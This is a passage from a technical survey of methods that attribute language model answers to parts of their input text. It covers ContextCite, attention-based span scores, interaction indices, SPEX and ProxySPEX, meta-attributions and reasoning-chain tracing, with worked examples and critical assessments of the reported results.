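Sentence scores can handle joint evidence within a sentence, because removing the sentence removes "never" and "fails" together. They have the same problem as token scores when the joint evidence is spread across sentences. Suppose two sentences matter, and the log odds of an answer are 4 when the model has enough evidence and −4 when it does not. The table shows the best linear fit without the penalty, when all selections of sentences are equally common. AND refers to the example of the key and the bag, and OR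 to the example of the two Tuesdays.

| Sentences present | AND, actual | AND, predicted | OR, actual | OR, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | −6 | −4 | −2 |
| One | −4 | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| Both | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Both sentences get a weight of 4 in either case. The two fits differ only in the constant $b$, which is −6 for AND and −2 for OR, and ContextCite returns the weights without the constant. The constant would not be enough to distinguish AND from OR in a longer text anyway, because it combines the effects of all the sentences.

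Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on three datasets. With only 32 ablations, it matched or beat average attention, gradients and leave-one-out. It also ranked a planted instruction as the most influential sentence in over 95% of attacks, although a single sentence usually decides the response in these attacks.

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) ran ContextCite on newer models and got mixed results. On Qwen3-8B, removing the five text segments ranked highest by AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out, damaged the response more than removing ContextCite's top five. ContextCite's sums still predicted the effect of random removals better.

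The size of that advantage varies with the dataset. On three models, the rank correlation between ContextCite's predictions and the actual effects was 0.90 to 0.97 for questions about one Wikipedia article, but 0.77 to 0.87 for HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several passages. Interactions between passages may explain only part of this difference, because the correlation was also only 0.83 and 0.84 for the two models with 8 billion parameters on MS MARCO, a set of ordinary search queries.

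### Span scores from attention

Ablations take many runs of the model, so some methods compute span scores from attention instead. *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) enlarges the span of the answer being explained rather than the span of source text. For example, in the answer "The company earned one million dollars and two million dollars in 2012 and 2013, respectively," the model cannot attend to "million dollars" or "in 2012" when it processes "one", because they come later, so its attention at that point may miss the document about 2012.

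The method has three steps:

1. For each word of the answer, average the attention weights over the heads of one middle layer and keep the two source tokens with the highest weights.
2. Use a parser, a program that finds the grammatical links in a sentence, to locate the nearest verb above the chosen word. For "one", this is "earned". Collect everything that depends on the verb, except parallel parts that belong to another fact, here "two million dollars" and "2013".
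3. Add up the source tokens' weights over all the collected words, and drop source tokens that stand apart from the others. These are often attention sinks.

Ding and colleagues tested whether the passage or sentence with the highest total was the one people had marked as the source. The table gives the accuracy in percent on two datasets.

| Answer words used | QuoteSum, Qwen2-7B | QuoteSum, Llama2-7B | VERI-GRAN, Qwen2-7B | VERI-GRAN, Llama2-7B |
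|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen span | 79.4 | 81.3 | 70.9 | 66.7 |
| Grammatically related words | 93.3 | 94.0 | 84.6 | 78.2 |
| The whole sentence | 92.5 | 93.2 | 79.9 | 76.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from using more of the answer, since taking the whole sentence does nearly as well as parsing it. Parsing adds 0.8 points on QuoteSum and 2.1 to 4.7 points on VERI-GRAN. It takes 54 milliseconds per span on QuoteSum, compared with about 2.9 seconds for a gradient method.

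Agreement with human labels tests plausibility, so Ding and colleagues also removed the selected passages. On QuoteSum with Qwen2-7B, this lowered the log-probability of the answer span by 6.17, compared with 4.08 without the added words and 6.41 for the best possible choice of one passage. These results are good evidence that the method finds a passage that matters. They provide little information about joint evidence, because the method adds up the weights and each test span has one correct source, whereas a phrase such as "more than in 2012" would need two.

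RCStat, a method by Mahapatra, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *RCSTAT*, scores spans of the source from the raw products of queries and keys, before softmax. Softmax can make moderately relevant tokens look negligible next to an attention sink. RCStat therefore compares raw scores directly. Let $X$ be a raw score between a token of the answer and a token of the span, and $Y$ a raw score between two tokens of the answer. The span's score in one head is the average of

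$$Z = \max(X - Y,\, 0)$$

A span's score is high if the answer matches the span better than it matches itself. Suppose $Y$ takes the values 2 and 4, and a span has raw scores of 5 and 1. Subtracting each value of $Y$ from each raw score and setting negative results to zero gives 3, 1, 0 and 0, which average 1. A span with raw scores of 3 and 3 gets only 0.5, although its raw scores have the same mean.

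The method computes this average for the whole text in every head and keeps the heads with the highest values. It then adds up each span's scores in those heads and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1 across all spans. For long answers, it replaces the average with an upper bound that is faster to compute.

On Llama-3.1-8B, Mahapatra and colleagues used 20 of the 1,024 heads and found the right passage for 93.9% of the spans in QuoteSum and 79.4% in VERI-GRAN. With all heads, accuracy was 90.5% and 77.9%. With the 20 lowest-ranked heads, it fell to 29.5% and 2.8%, so the ranking separates useful heads from less useful ones.

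RCStat scores a span from the scores of its individual tokens, so its name for a span can mislead. When it computes the average directly, a two-token span's score is the mean of the two tokens' separate scores. The upper bound is not an exact mean, but it uses the same single-token scores. RCStat never measures what happens when both tokens are absent, so it cannot distinguish tokens that work only together from tokens that each help a little.

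### Groups that a network learns

Sentences and phrases group neighbouring words, but the key and the bag could be pages apart. Sum-of-Parts, the method of You and colleagues, learns which tokens to group. It follows from their proof that suitable groups can remove the error of additive scores. Unlike the other methods in this section, it changes how the model makes its prediction:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i\, h(g_i \odot x)$$

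A trained attention module produces the groups $g_1, \dots, g_m$, each with 20% of the tokens, which may come from anywhere in the text. The original model $h$, whose weights stay fixed, makes a separate prediction from each group with all other tokens masked. A second trained module gives each group a weight $c_i$, which is often zero. The two modules learn from the correct answers alone, so nobody has to label the groups.

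The prediction is a weighted sum by construction, so the group scores account for it exactly. The model $h$ processes all the tokens in a group together, so it can combine "the key is in the blue bag" with "the blue bag is in the car" when both are in the same group.

Sum-of-Parts had modest results on text. You et al. tested it with BERT on MultiRC, a dataset of questions that require reading several sentences of a paragraph. It got 36.6% of the answers wrong, compared with 31.8% for the unmodified model. A simpler method that keeps one group, the 20% of tokens with the highest scores from random masking, also had an error rate of 36.6%. On this task, learning up to 20 groups was no more accurate than selecting one group with the simpler method.

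Overlap with the sentences people had marked as evidence was also low, at 0.176 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no better than for two competing methods. The clearest gains were on images, where the error rate was 26.7%, compared with 30.6% for the next best method, and where five groups did about as well as 20.

The explanation also describes the new model, which makes more mistakes than the original. Someone who wants to know why the original model gave an answer learns only how it responds to fragments of the text. And a group's score does not show whether the answer needs every token in the group or just one.

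### Where the boundaries go

The choice of units can change the scores even when the model stays the same. For example, the two sentences that mention Tuesday each have a leave-one-out score of 0 when scored separately, but a score of 1 when scored as a single unit.

Shapley values also depend on where the boundaries between units fall. If the sentence about the key and the sentence about the bag are each one unit, each gets 1/2. If a text splitter cuts the first sentence into "The key is in" and "the blue bag", and the answer needs both pieces, all three units get 1/3. The first sentence's total then rises to 2/3 and the second's falls to 1/3, although the answer still depends on both sentences.

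Larger units avoid many such problems but give less detail. Scoring the entire text as one unit loses no joint evidence, but it shows only that the text matters. Even a single example in a prompt can be too large a unit. Miglani and colleagues asked a model to judge a favourable film review and scored each of four example reviews in the prompt as one unit. All four made the answer "Positive" less likely. The strongest effect, −0.28, came from a favourable review labelled "Positive". The score doesn't show whether the model reacted to the wording, the label or the format.

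### When the model already knows the answer

Removing a larger unit deals with copies in the text, but it cannot remove what the model learned in training. Trinh and colleagues tested how this knowledge affects ContextCite, AttriBoT and two related methods, TracLLM and TokenShapley. They trained three models further on a collection of documents, then used 1,987 multiple-choice questions about computer security. Each question came with six passages, three from that collection and three from outside it.

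Trinh and colleagues argue that if scores depended only on what a passage contributes to the answer, the extra training should not change the ranking of the passages. Agreement between the rankings before and after training was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. The measure gives most weight to the top places, and two random orders of six passages would average a little over 0.3, so some of the rankings agreed hardly more than they would by chance. Further training also changes a model in other ways, so the overlap in knowledge may not explain all of the disagreement.

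The scores also did not show which passages contained material from the training collection. The best method classified 52% of passages correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even before the extra training, removing the top-ranked passage often had little effect on accuracy. Trinh and colleagues measured how much the six passages improved accuracy and what share of that gain depended on the top-ranked one. For ContextCite on Qwen3-32B, keeping only this passage preserved 57% of the gain, while removing it lost 7%, as expected when the passages contain redundant evidence. The figures for Llama-3-8B are less reliable. For three of the four methods, they are all multiples of one eighth, as they would be if the passages had added only eight correct answers.

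Whether a low score is a mistake depends on the goal of attribution. Cohen-Wang and colleagues want to know which sentences caused the response, and they think no sentence should get credit when the model relies on its training. Trinh and colleagues want a passage that supports the answer to keep its credit even if the model already knows the fact. Both goals are reasonable, but removal can only address the first.

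The difference matters when software acts on the scores. In an example from Trinh and colleagues, a page of documentation correctly states that a command works in version 1 of a programming library. If the model can state this without the page, the page may score near zero. A system that discards low-scoring passages would then delete the page a user needs to check the answer.

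## Scoring interactions between tokens

A group's score measures how much its tokens matter together, but not how they combine. An interaction score compares the group's effect with the effects of its smaller parts. It is positive for the sentences about the key and the bag, which are useful only together, and negative for the two Tuesdays, which duplicate each other. Some methods look for such combinations in a model's attention, while others mask parts of the text and compare the outputs.

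### Attention links

AtAttr, which Hao and colleagues proposed in 2020, gives a score to each attention weight, and so to a link between two positions. It applies integrated gradients to the weights instead of the input. If $A$ stands for the attention weights, $a$ for one of them, and $F(A)$ for the model's output with those weights in place, the link's score is

$$\text{Attr}(a) = a \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial a}\, d\alpha$$

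At $\alpha = 0$ no position attends to any other, and at $\alpha = 1$ the weights have their actual values. The integral adds up the effect of a small change in the link as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. Summing over heads and layers gives one number for each pair of positions.

In the version that Ye and colleagues compared with their own, $\alpha$ scales all the layers together. This makes links on long routes look weak. Suppose an answer depends on one link in each of three layers, each with a weight of 1, and the output is the product of the three weights. When all three weights shrink to $\alpha$, the gradient for any one of them is $\alpha^2$, so each link's score is

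$$\int_0^1 \alpha^2\, d\alpha = \tfrac13$$

A link that produces the same output by itself would score 1, although cutting it or any of the three links removes the whole output that depends on it. LAtAttr, the version by Ye and colleagues, scales one layer at a time and leaves the others intact. The gradient is then 1 throughout, so each of the three links scores 1. The disadvantage is that the scores no longer add up to the output, since they total 3 and the output is 1.

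In the tests with changed facts, LAtAttr's lead over AtAttr was largest on comparison questions, although the correction should matter most on multi-step questions because they need long routes.

Strong links to two tokens don't show that the tokens interact. In "a warm, funny film", the last position may receive information from both adjectives and add it together, so both links score highly even though the adjectives contribute independently. Conversely, "never" and "fails" may interact without a link between them if the last position receives information from both and a feed-forward block combines it. Links show where information moved, so whether two tokens depend on each other has to be determined from the model's output.

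### What counts as an interaction

For two tokens $i$ and $j$ in a longer text, the interaction depends on which other tokens are present. With $S$ for that set, it is

$$I_{ij}(S) = \bigl[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\bigr] - \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the effect of adding token $i$ when $j$ is present, and the second is its effect when $j$ is absent.

Suppose the story of the key has a third sentence, "The car is in the garage", and the model is asked which building the key is in. The first two sentences have an interaction of 0 when the third is missing, because the model can't answer without it, and 1 when it is present. If three sentences each mention Tuesday, any two of them have an interaction of −1 when the third is missing and 0 when it is present.

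Archipelago, which Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, introduced, checks both extremes. It squares a pair's interaction with all other tokens present, does the same with all of them masked, and averages the two squares. The pairs in both examples therefore get a strength of 1/2. Archipelago then merges overlapping pairs into larger sets and scores each set by what it does alone:

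$$\phi(B) = v(B) - v(\varnothing)$$

Tsang and colleagues chose this score because the sign of an interaction can be confusing. In an invented example, "bad" lowers a sentiment score by 2, "awful" lowers it by 2, and both together lower it by 3. Their interaction is +1, because the second word lowers the score by less than it would alone. On a heat map, that positive value would make the two negative words look like praise. Archipelago instead gives the pair −3, their combined effect on the score.

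This is easier to read, but it loses information about how the tokens combine. The set of three sentences about the key scores 1, and so does the set of three Tuesdays. Squaring also removes the sign, which could have distinguished the two sets.

Testing tokens only with all the others present and with all the others masked can miss an interaction. Suppose a text names five people at a meeting that needs three for a quorum, and the model determines whether there was a quorum. For any pair of names, the answer is yes when the other three are present and no when they are masked, whether or not the pair is included. All ten pairs therefore get a strength of 0, and each name alone also scores 0, although together the names determine the answer. Tsang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that real words rarely interact in a special way with blanks. That is plausible for a phrase such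 as "not very bad", but it fails for questions about thresholds.

The Shapley–Taylor index uses all the intermediate cases. As Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, define it for pairs, it is a weighted average of the interaction over every possible set of other tokens:

$$\psi_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{2}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\; I_{ij}(S)$$

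Each single token gets its keep-one score, and all the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. In the quorum example, each of the ten pairs gets 0.1.

Faith-Shap, another extension of the Shapley value, instead assigns scores to single tokens and pairs so that their sums predict the model's output as closely as possible over all subsets, weighting the subsets as the Shapley value does. The garage example shows how much the definitions differ. In the table, the "pure interaction" is a set's effect minus the effects of all its smaller subsets.

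| Method | Each sentence | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure interaction | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor, up to pairs | 0 | 1/3 | – |
| Faith-Shap, up to pairs | −1/6 | 1/2 | – |
| Archipelago | – | – | 1 |

Only a method that scores triples can be exact here. When scores stop at pairs, Shapley–Taylor correctly predicts 0 for one sentence but predicts 1/3 for two, where the model's output is still 0. Faith-Shap predicts −1/6 for one sentence and 1/6 for two. Its total squared error is half as large, but it gives a negative score to sentences that never make the answer less likely. Neither result is a mistake, but someone who reads −1/6 as "this sentence makes the garage less likely" has misunderstood what Faith-Shap measures, and can't tell that from the score alone.

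### Too many sets to list

The number of sets of $d$ tokens in a text of $n$ tokens grows roughly as $n^d$. A text of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs, 166,167,000 triples and about 8 trillion sets of five. Even Archipelago, which needs only two contexts per pair, takes about a million runs of the model for this text, because it has to test each pair both masked and kept.

Fitting the scores by regression, as one can with Faith-Shap, takes fewer runs but still requires a coefficient for every set. *SPEX* notes that earlier benchmarks for interaction scores contained no text with more than about 20 features. Searching a longer text requires a way to find the important sets without listing all the others.

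### How SPEX finds the important sets

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, starts by rewriting the model's output as a sum of contributions from sets of tokens. For a text in which the tokens in $S$ remain,

$$v(S) = \sum_{K \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap K|}\, F(K)$$

$F(K)$ is the Fourier coefficient of the set $K$. The sum adds it when an even number of the set's tokens are present and subtracts it when the number is odd. For "never fails", the outputs were 0 with neither word, −1 with either one and +1 with both. The coefficients are −1/4 for the empty set, −1/4 for each word and +3/4 for the pair, so the pair's coefficient is the largest in magnitude. For two tokens, the pair's coefficient is always a quarter of their interaction.

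There are still $2^n$ coefficients, but SPEX relies on nearly all of them being close to zero. To choose which masked texts to run, it uses, for example, eight switches, each wired at random to about half of the tokens. A token stays in the text when an odd number of its switches are on. The switches have $2^8 = 256$ settings, so the model reads 256 masked texts. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 numbers, called buckets, each of which is the sum of the coefficients of many sets. If only a few sets matter, most buckets contain at most one large coefficient. SPEX repeats the procedure with three independent wirings, because two important sets that share a bucket in one wiring will probably fall into different buckets in another.

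A large number in a bucket shows that an important set is there, but not which one. To identify the set, SPEX takes a fixed list of tokens and, in all 256 texts, removes those that are present and restores those that are absent. The set's coefficient changes sign only if the set contains an odd number of tokens from the list, so each list gives one yes-or-no clue about which tokens are in the set.

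A few questions are enough to identify a set with a single token. If the lists correspond to the binary digits of each word's position, then "never", the third word of "Her acting never fails to impress", gives the answers 0, 1, 1. "Fails", the fourth, gives 1, 0, 0. But the pair gives 1, 1, 1, the same answers as the seventh word of a longer sentence. SPEX therefore takes its lists from a BCH code, a scheme engineers use to correct errors in transmitted data. These lists can distinguish all sets of up to five tokens, and a standard decoding algorithm recovers the set from the answers. When a set has fewer than five members, the additional answers help estimate its coefficient despite noise.

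Once SPEX has decoded a set in one wiring, it uses the estimate to correct the buckets in the others. A bucket with two large coefficients may then have only one left to identify. SPEX repeats this process until the estimates stop changing. The result is a surrogate function $\hat v$, the Fourier sum over only the identified sets. One can calculate Shapley values, pure interactions or any of the other scores from the surrogate without running the model again.

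With these settings, the number of runs is about

$$3 \times 2^8 \times 5 \times \log_2 n$$

For 1,000 tokens, this is about 38,000. That is a tiny share of the possible sets, but still far more than the 32 runs ContextCite needed for its 98-sentence example.

Using Fourier coefficients also makes the search less sensitive to noise. Computing a pure interaction among five tokens requires adding and subtracting 32 outputs, so independent random errors in the outputs grow by a factor of about 5.7. A Fourier coefficient is an average, so these errors tend to cancel.

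### Sentiment, HotpotQA and DROP

*SPEX* tests the method on the words of film reviews, the sentences of HotpotQA articles, and the words of paragraphs from DROP, a dataset whose questions require adding, counting or sorting. A small DistilBERT model judged the reviews, and Llama-3.2-3B answered the questions. The main measure is how well the surrogate predicts the output for 10,000 random masks per text:

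$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \bigl(\hat v(S) - v(S)\bigr)^2}{\sum_S \bigl(v(S) - \bar v\bigr)^2}$$

where $\bar v$ is the average output. A perfect surrogate has an $R^2$ of 1, and always predicting the average gives 0.

On short texts, SPEX did about as well as the best methods that list every set of tokens, but the running time of those methods rose steeply with length. On long texts, where those methods are infeasible, SPEX predicted the outputs better than additive scores on all three datasets, by up to about 20%. It also identified more influential sets of tokens to remove. An additive method removes the tokens with the highest scores, so it would not select two Tuesdays with scores of zero, but a surrogate that includes interactions can show that removing both will change the answer.

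These results are good for predicting the effects of random masking, but that is not quite what a reader of a heat map wants to know. For a 500-word review, almost all random selections keep between 210 and 290 words. A surrogate can predict the results for such fragments well and still be wrong about the complete review with one phrase missing. As in any deletion test, the model may also react to the text being damaged. An interaction score is more vulnerable to this problem than a deletion score because it compares at least four versions of the text instead of two. It can also depend heavily on what replaces the masked tokens, as the tests on artificial languages showed.

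The SPEX paper also compares the method's sets for HotpotQA with the sentences that people had labeled as necessary. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than third-order versions of Faith-Shap and a related index, and it needed fewer masks. But any set that contains only labeled sentences gets a perfect score, even if a necessary sentence is missing, so the measure isn't a strict test of finding the right combination.

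More convincing evidence comes from a text of 128 sentences, three of which were needed for the answer. SPEX ranked that triple as the most important of the 341,376 possible. The method can therefore find a combination of separate sentences in a long text, though one example can't show how often it does.

The other case study is an altered version of the trolley problem. In the original, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and pulling a lever would divert it. Here, the trolley is heading away from them, and pulling the lever might strain a muscle. When asked whether "You should not pull the lever" is true or false, GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

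SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". *SPEX* suggests that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle. The set of words supports that reading better than "trolley" alone, because it contains the main elements of the original puzzle. A direct test would be to retell the altered puzzle with a shopping cart and a rope and see whether the model still makes the mistake.

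### When the important sets are few

*SPEX* acknowledges that its method can fail without sparsity. Whether a text is sparse depends on how its evidence combines. The garage example, an AND of three sentences, has eight Fourier coefficients, each 1/8 or −1/8. An AND of ten sentences has 1,024, all smaller than 0.001 in magnitude. Ten copies of one fact also produce 1,024 coefficients, all just as small except the constant. The evidence in both cases is easy to describe in words, but the decoder has no large coefficient to find.

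Parity is the opposite case. However many times the lamp's switch is flipped, only one coefficient besides the constant is nonzero, but it belongs to the set of all the flips. With 20 flips, that set is far larger than the five tokens that SPEX's lists can identify. Aggregation questions are difficult for a similar reason. The answer "60 positive reviews" requires all 60 reviews, so its Fourier form spreads over an enormous number of sets.

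The language tasks in these tests seem sparse enough for short lists to work. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needed only about 200 coefficients to match the accuracy of the full representation on film reviews and image captions.

### ProxySPEX: letting decision trees do the search

Butler and colleagues also noticed that when a set of tokens has a large coefficient, its smaller subsets usually do too. For example, if "never", "fails" and "impress" have a large coefficient as a triple, then pairs of these words usually have large coefficients. To measure this, they took each set with one of the $k$ largest coefficients, formed every subset that leaves out one token, and calculated the share of these subsets whose coefficients were also among the $k$ largest. The average share was above 80% on 20 examples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task.

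ProxySPEX uses this pattern to run the model fewer times. It masks random selections of tokens, records the outputs, and fits gradient-boosted trees to them, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of the ones before it. A tree that splits on whether "fails" is present and then, within one branch, on whether "never" is present represents an interaction between the two words. ProxySPEX converts the trees into Fourier coefficients, keeps the largest and, if it helps, uses regression to adjust them to the recorded outputs.

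This method needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX for the same accuracy. For a text with 100 features, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs and this method needs about 2,000. The speedup is less than tenfold because fitting the trees also takes time. It was about threefold for the small sentiment model and about fivefold for the larger captioning model, and it should be greater for models that take longer to run.

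A method that can represent interactions may do worse than one that ignores them if it has too few masked runs. Given $8n\log_2 n$ masks, or about 5,300 for 100 features, ProxySPEX chose more influential features to remove than an additive model on all four datasets. SPEX beat the additive model only on film reviews, because it did not have enough data on the other three. According to Butler and colleagues, SHAP, a popular additive score, has a negative $R^2$ on these tasks, meaning it predicts masked outputs worse than a constant does.

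A decision tree is built one split at a time, so the first split has to improve the prediction on its own. When Ann and Ben each flip the switch, the lamp is on in half of the random masks whether or not Ann's sentence is present, and the same is true of Ben's. Splitting on either sentence therefore helps only after the tree has split on the other. The subject and verb in "The keys are here" pose the same problem when the masks swap singular for plural. ProxySPEX is therefore better suited to facts that complete or duplicate each other than to evidence that matters only through whether its parts match.

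### Which words change another word's score

The list of sets from SPEX replaces the heat map. Baniecki and colleagues instead keep the heat map and explain each of its numbers. Their method takes any per-token score $\phi_i$ and asks how much each other token raises or lowers it. With token $i$ always present, the other tokens enter the text in random order, and the contribution of token $j$ is the average change in $\phi_i$ when it enters:

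$$\varphi_{j \to i} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{1}{(n-1)\binom{n-2}{|S|}} \Bigl[\phi_i(S \cup \{i,j\}) - \phi_i(S \cup \{i\})\Bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i(S)$ is token $i$'s score when the text contains only the tokens in $S$. The result is a meta-attribution. Together with $\phi_i(\{i\})$, the score of the token alone, these contributions add up exactly to the original score.

For "never fails", this explains why "never" had a Shapley value of +0.5, which made it look like praise. Its score alone is −1, and the presence of "fails" adds +1.5. A reader who sees both numbers learns that "never" is negative by itself and that "fails" reverses it. "Never" also adds +1.5 to the score of "fails", so the full interaction is 3.

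For Shapley values, the effect of one token's presence on another token's score is always equal in both directions, but for scores that use gradients or attention, the two directions can differ. In a radiology note about "pulmonary embolism", for example, Baniecki and colleagues found that the presence of "embolism" raised the score of "pulmonary", while the presence of "pulmonary" lowered the score of "embolism". This difference describes how the scoring method divides credit between the words, and is not evidence that one word acts on the other in that direction inside the model.

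Those scores came from AttnLRP, a method that passes credit backwards from the output through the network, with special rules for attention. Baniecki and colleagues applied meta-attributions to AttnLRP in eight versions of Gemma 3, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They wrote 21 prompts and labelled two to four pairs of interacting tokens in each, such as "not" and "bad", "false" and "positive", or "system" and "prompt". They measured how many labelled pairs ranked in the top 15% of all pairs, or in a smaller top share. Model size made no significant difference. Repeated words, such as two mentions of "market", sometimes had negative interactions, which is expected when evidence is redundant.

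The design gives plain AttnLRP a difficult task, however. Its score for a pair was the absolute value of the sum of the two tokens' scores, so a pair with +3 and −3 got 0 and fell to the bottom of the ranking. Baniecki and colleagues chose this deliberately because single-token scores hide the most in such pairs. But a user would notice two strongly coloured words anyway, so adding the absolute values of the scores would have been a fairer comparison. The labels also record which words people expect to interact, so agreement with them measures plausibility. Baniecki and colleagues call the study a systematic qualitative showcase and say that a rigorous comparison would also need tests of faithfulness.

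The method takes a lot of computation for long prompts. AttnLRP has to produce scores for each masked version of the prompt, and the budget for $n$ tokens was $32(n-1)$ versions, or 1,568 for 50 tokens.

### Second derivatives, but one score per token

Some methods use mathematics associated with interactions and then return an ordinary heat map. In Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, the score of token $i$ for a generated token is

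$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,\bigl(\beta\, H_i + \gamma\, D_i\bigr)$$

$M_i$ traces attention back from the generated token, as rollout does, and accounts for the size of the value vectors. $D_i$ measures how much the model's probabilities change when token $i$ is masked. $H_i$ comes from the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the output. Both weights, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, were 0.5 in the experiments.

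Second derivatives generally capture interactions that plain gradients miss, as Pramanik and colleagues argue, but the formula for $H_i$ uses only the part of the Hessian in which both derivatives are with respect to token $i$. It leaves out the parts that contain interactions between different tokens. Suppose each token's input is a single number and the output is $x_1 x_2$, which consists entirely of an interaction between the two tokens. The second derivative with respect to each input alone is 0, so $H_i$ would be 0 for both tokens. The interaction appears only in the mixed derivative, which is 1.

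$H_i$ measures how sharply the output curves as one token's vector changes, which is useful when the plain gradient is close to zero, but it does not measure interactions between tokens. The masking term does not measure them either, because it removes only one token at a time. It assigns almost no score to either of the two occurrences of "Tuesday", since the other one remains in the input.

HETA's reported results are very strong. On a task where Llama-3.1-70B has to connect two related words across distracting sentences, HETA scored 9.9 on a soft version of the comprehensiveness test, while the next best method scored 1.55. But Huang and Chan showed that soft tests depend heavily on how much text each method's scores remove, so a lead this large should be checked by comparing the methods with equal amounts of text removed.

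Pramanik and colleagues also built 2,000 test paragraphs, each with a passage from a story followed by a scientific passage that answers a question. Their measure is the share of the total score on relevant tokens in the scientific passage minus the share on the story. A difference between two shares of the same total must lie between −1 and 1, but the reported values for HETA range from 4.25 to 5.10, so they can't follow the stated definition. GPT-4o and GPT-5 supplied the labels, although the paper sometimes describes the labels as human. Since one passage contains the whole answer, even a sound result would be evidence about locating a fact, not about combining several.

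HETA also needs more time and memory than simpler methods, especially for long texts. That is a lot of extra computation for someone interested in joint evidence, because the score still can't show which tokens belong together.

### Tokens, pairs of tokens or pairs of spans

Even a correct list of interactions can be hard to use, because a pair such as "USA" and "California" does not show which statements the model connected. One can instead build a network of the links between tokens and use a clustering algorithm to find groups with many strong links. Consecutive tokens in a group form spans, so the explanation consists of pairs of phrases. In the fact-checking example, it would connect "Rodney King riots" in the claim with the same phrase in the evidence.

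Sun, Pepa Atanasova and Isabelle Augenstein compared scores for single tokens, token pairs and span pairs in a study first published in 2025 and reprinted in Sun's thesis. Span pairs did best on most of the properties they measured. The exception was a conflict between comprehensiveness and agreement with the words people had marked. An explanation can contain the phrases a person would choose but miss text whose removal changes the answer, or the reverse.

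The result supports presenting interactions as pairs of phrases. It doesn't establish that a given pair interacts in the sense of the formulas above, since two phrases that contribute independently can also score well on agreement and removal tests. Phrase pairs also cover more words than token pairs, which gives them an advantage in any test where removing more text raises the score.

Set-based formats can also be hard to read. ProxySPEX's 200 coefficients are few compared with $2^n$, but nobody can take in 200 overlapping sets at a glance. Fourier coefficients are especially hard to read directly. In the garage example, the Fourier form has seven sets with alternating signs, plus a constant, while the pure interaction form has a single entry. Converting the surrogate into pure interactions fixes this for an AND, but for ten copies of one fact it produces 1,023 entries, although "any one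 of these ten is enough" would be a complete description.

*SPEX* acknowledges that examining interactions by hand can be slow and that useful displays differ between text and images. Archipelago shortens the list of interactions by merging overlapping pairs, but a chain of overlapping pairs can merge a whole paragraph into one set. Meta-attributions let the reader start with a single word instead. A prompt of 50 tokens has 2,450 directed pairs, but a reader asking why "never" has a positive score needs only the score the word has on its own and the contributions of the other 49 tokens to it.

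## Tracing evidence through intermediate steps

Interaction scores compare different versions of the input, so they don't show what happens between the input and the answer. A reasoning model may write pages of text before it answers, and any transformer computes many intermediate steps inside the network. Tracing the evidence through these steps can show where the model combined two facts.

### Answers that draw on the model's own sentences

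Suppose a model is given the text "The key is in the blue bag. The blue bag is in the car. The car is in the garage" and asked which building the key is in. It reasons in writing and produces "The key is in the blue bag. So the key is in the car. So the key is in the garage." It can write the last sentence using only its own second sentence and the third fact in the original text. A method that scores the last sentence directly may therefore give no credit to the first two facts.

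Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*. They asked Qwen3-8B questions that require several items scattered through a long text, then applied AttnLRP to its correct answers. When the model reasoned first, its reasoning received about 80% of the total attribution score, and over 90% when the reasoning was longer. The share of the input tokens known to matter that ranked in the top 10% fell from 26% without reasoning to below 10% with it. Because the ranking excluded the model's own text, this fall shows that the order of the input tokens got worse, not just that the input received a smaller share of the score.

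Giving credit to the reasoning is not a mistake, however. If $x$ is the input text, $r$ the written reasoning and $y$ the answer, then

$$\log P(r, y \mid x) = \log P(r \mid x) + \log P(y \mid x, r)$$

A direct score for the answer measures only the last term, which takes the model's reasoning as given. If we delete "The blue bag is in the car" but keep the model's sentence "So the key is in the car", the answer will hardly change. The deleted sentence matters to the first term, because without it the model would probably not have reached that conclusion. We therefore need both terms to identify which parts of the source led to the answer.

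### Passing credit back along a chain

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduces CAGE, a method that traces credit from the answer back to the prompt. CAGE builds a graph with one node for each sentence of the prompt and the response. Each link goes from an earlier sentence to a later generated one, and its weight is the earlier sentence's share of the direct influence on the later one. The table gives invented weights for the example, and each row adds up to 1.

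| Generated sentence | Text: key in bag | Text: bag in car | Text: car in garage | Generated 1 | Generated 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Key in bag | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 2. Key in car | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | – |
| 3. Key in garage | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The direct scores for the answer are in the last row. The three sentences of the text get 0, 0 and 0.3, and the other 0.7 goes to the model's own sentences.

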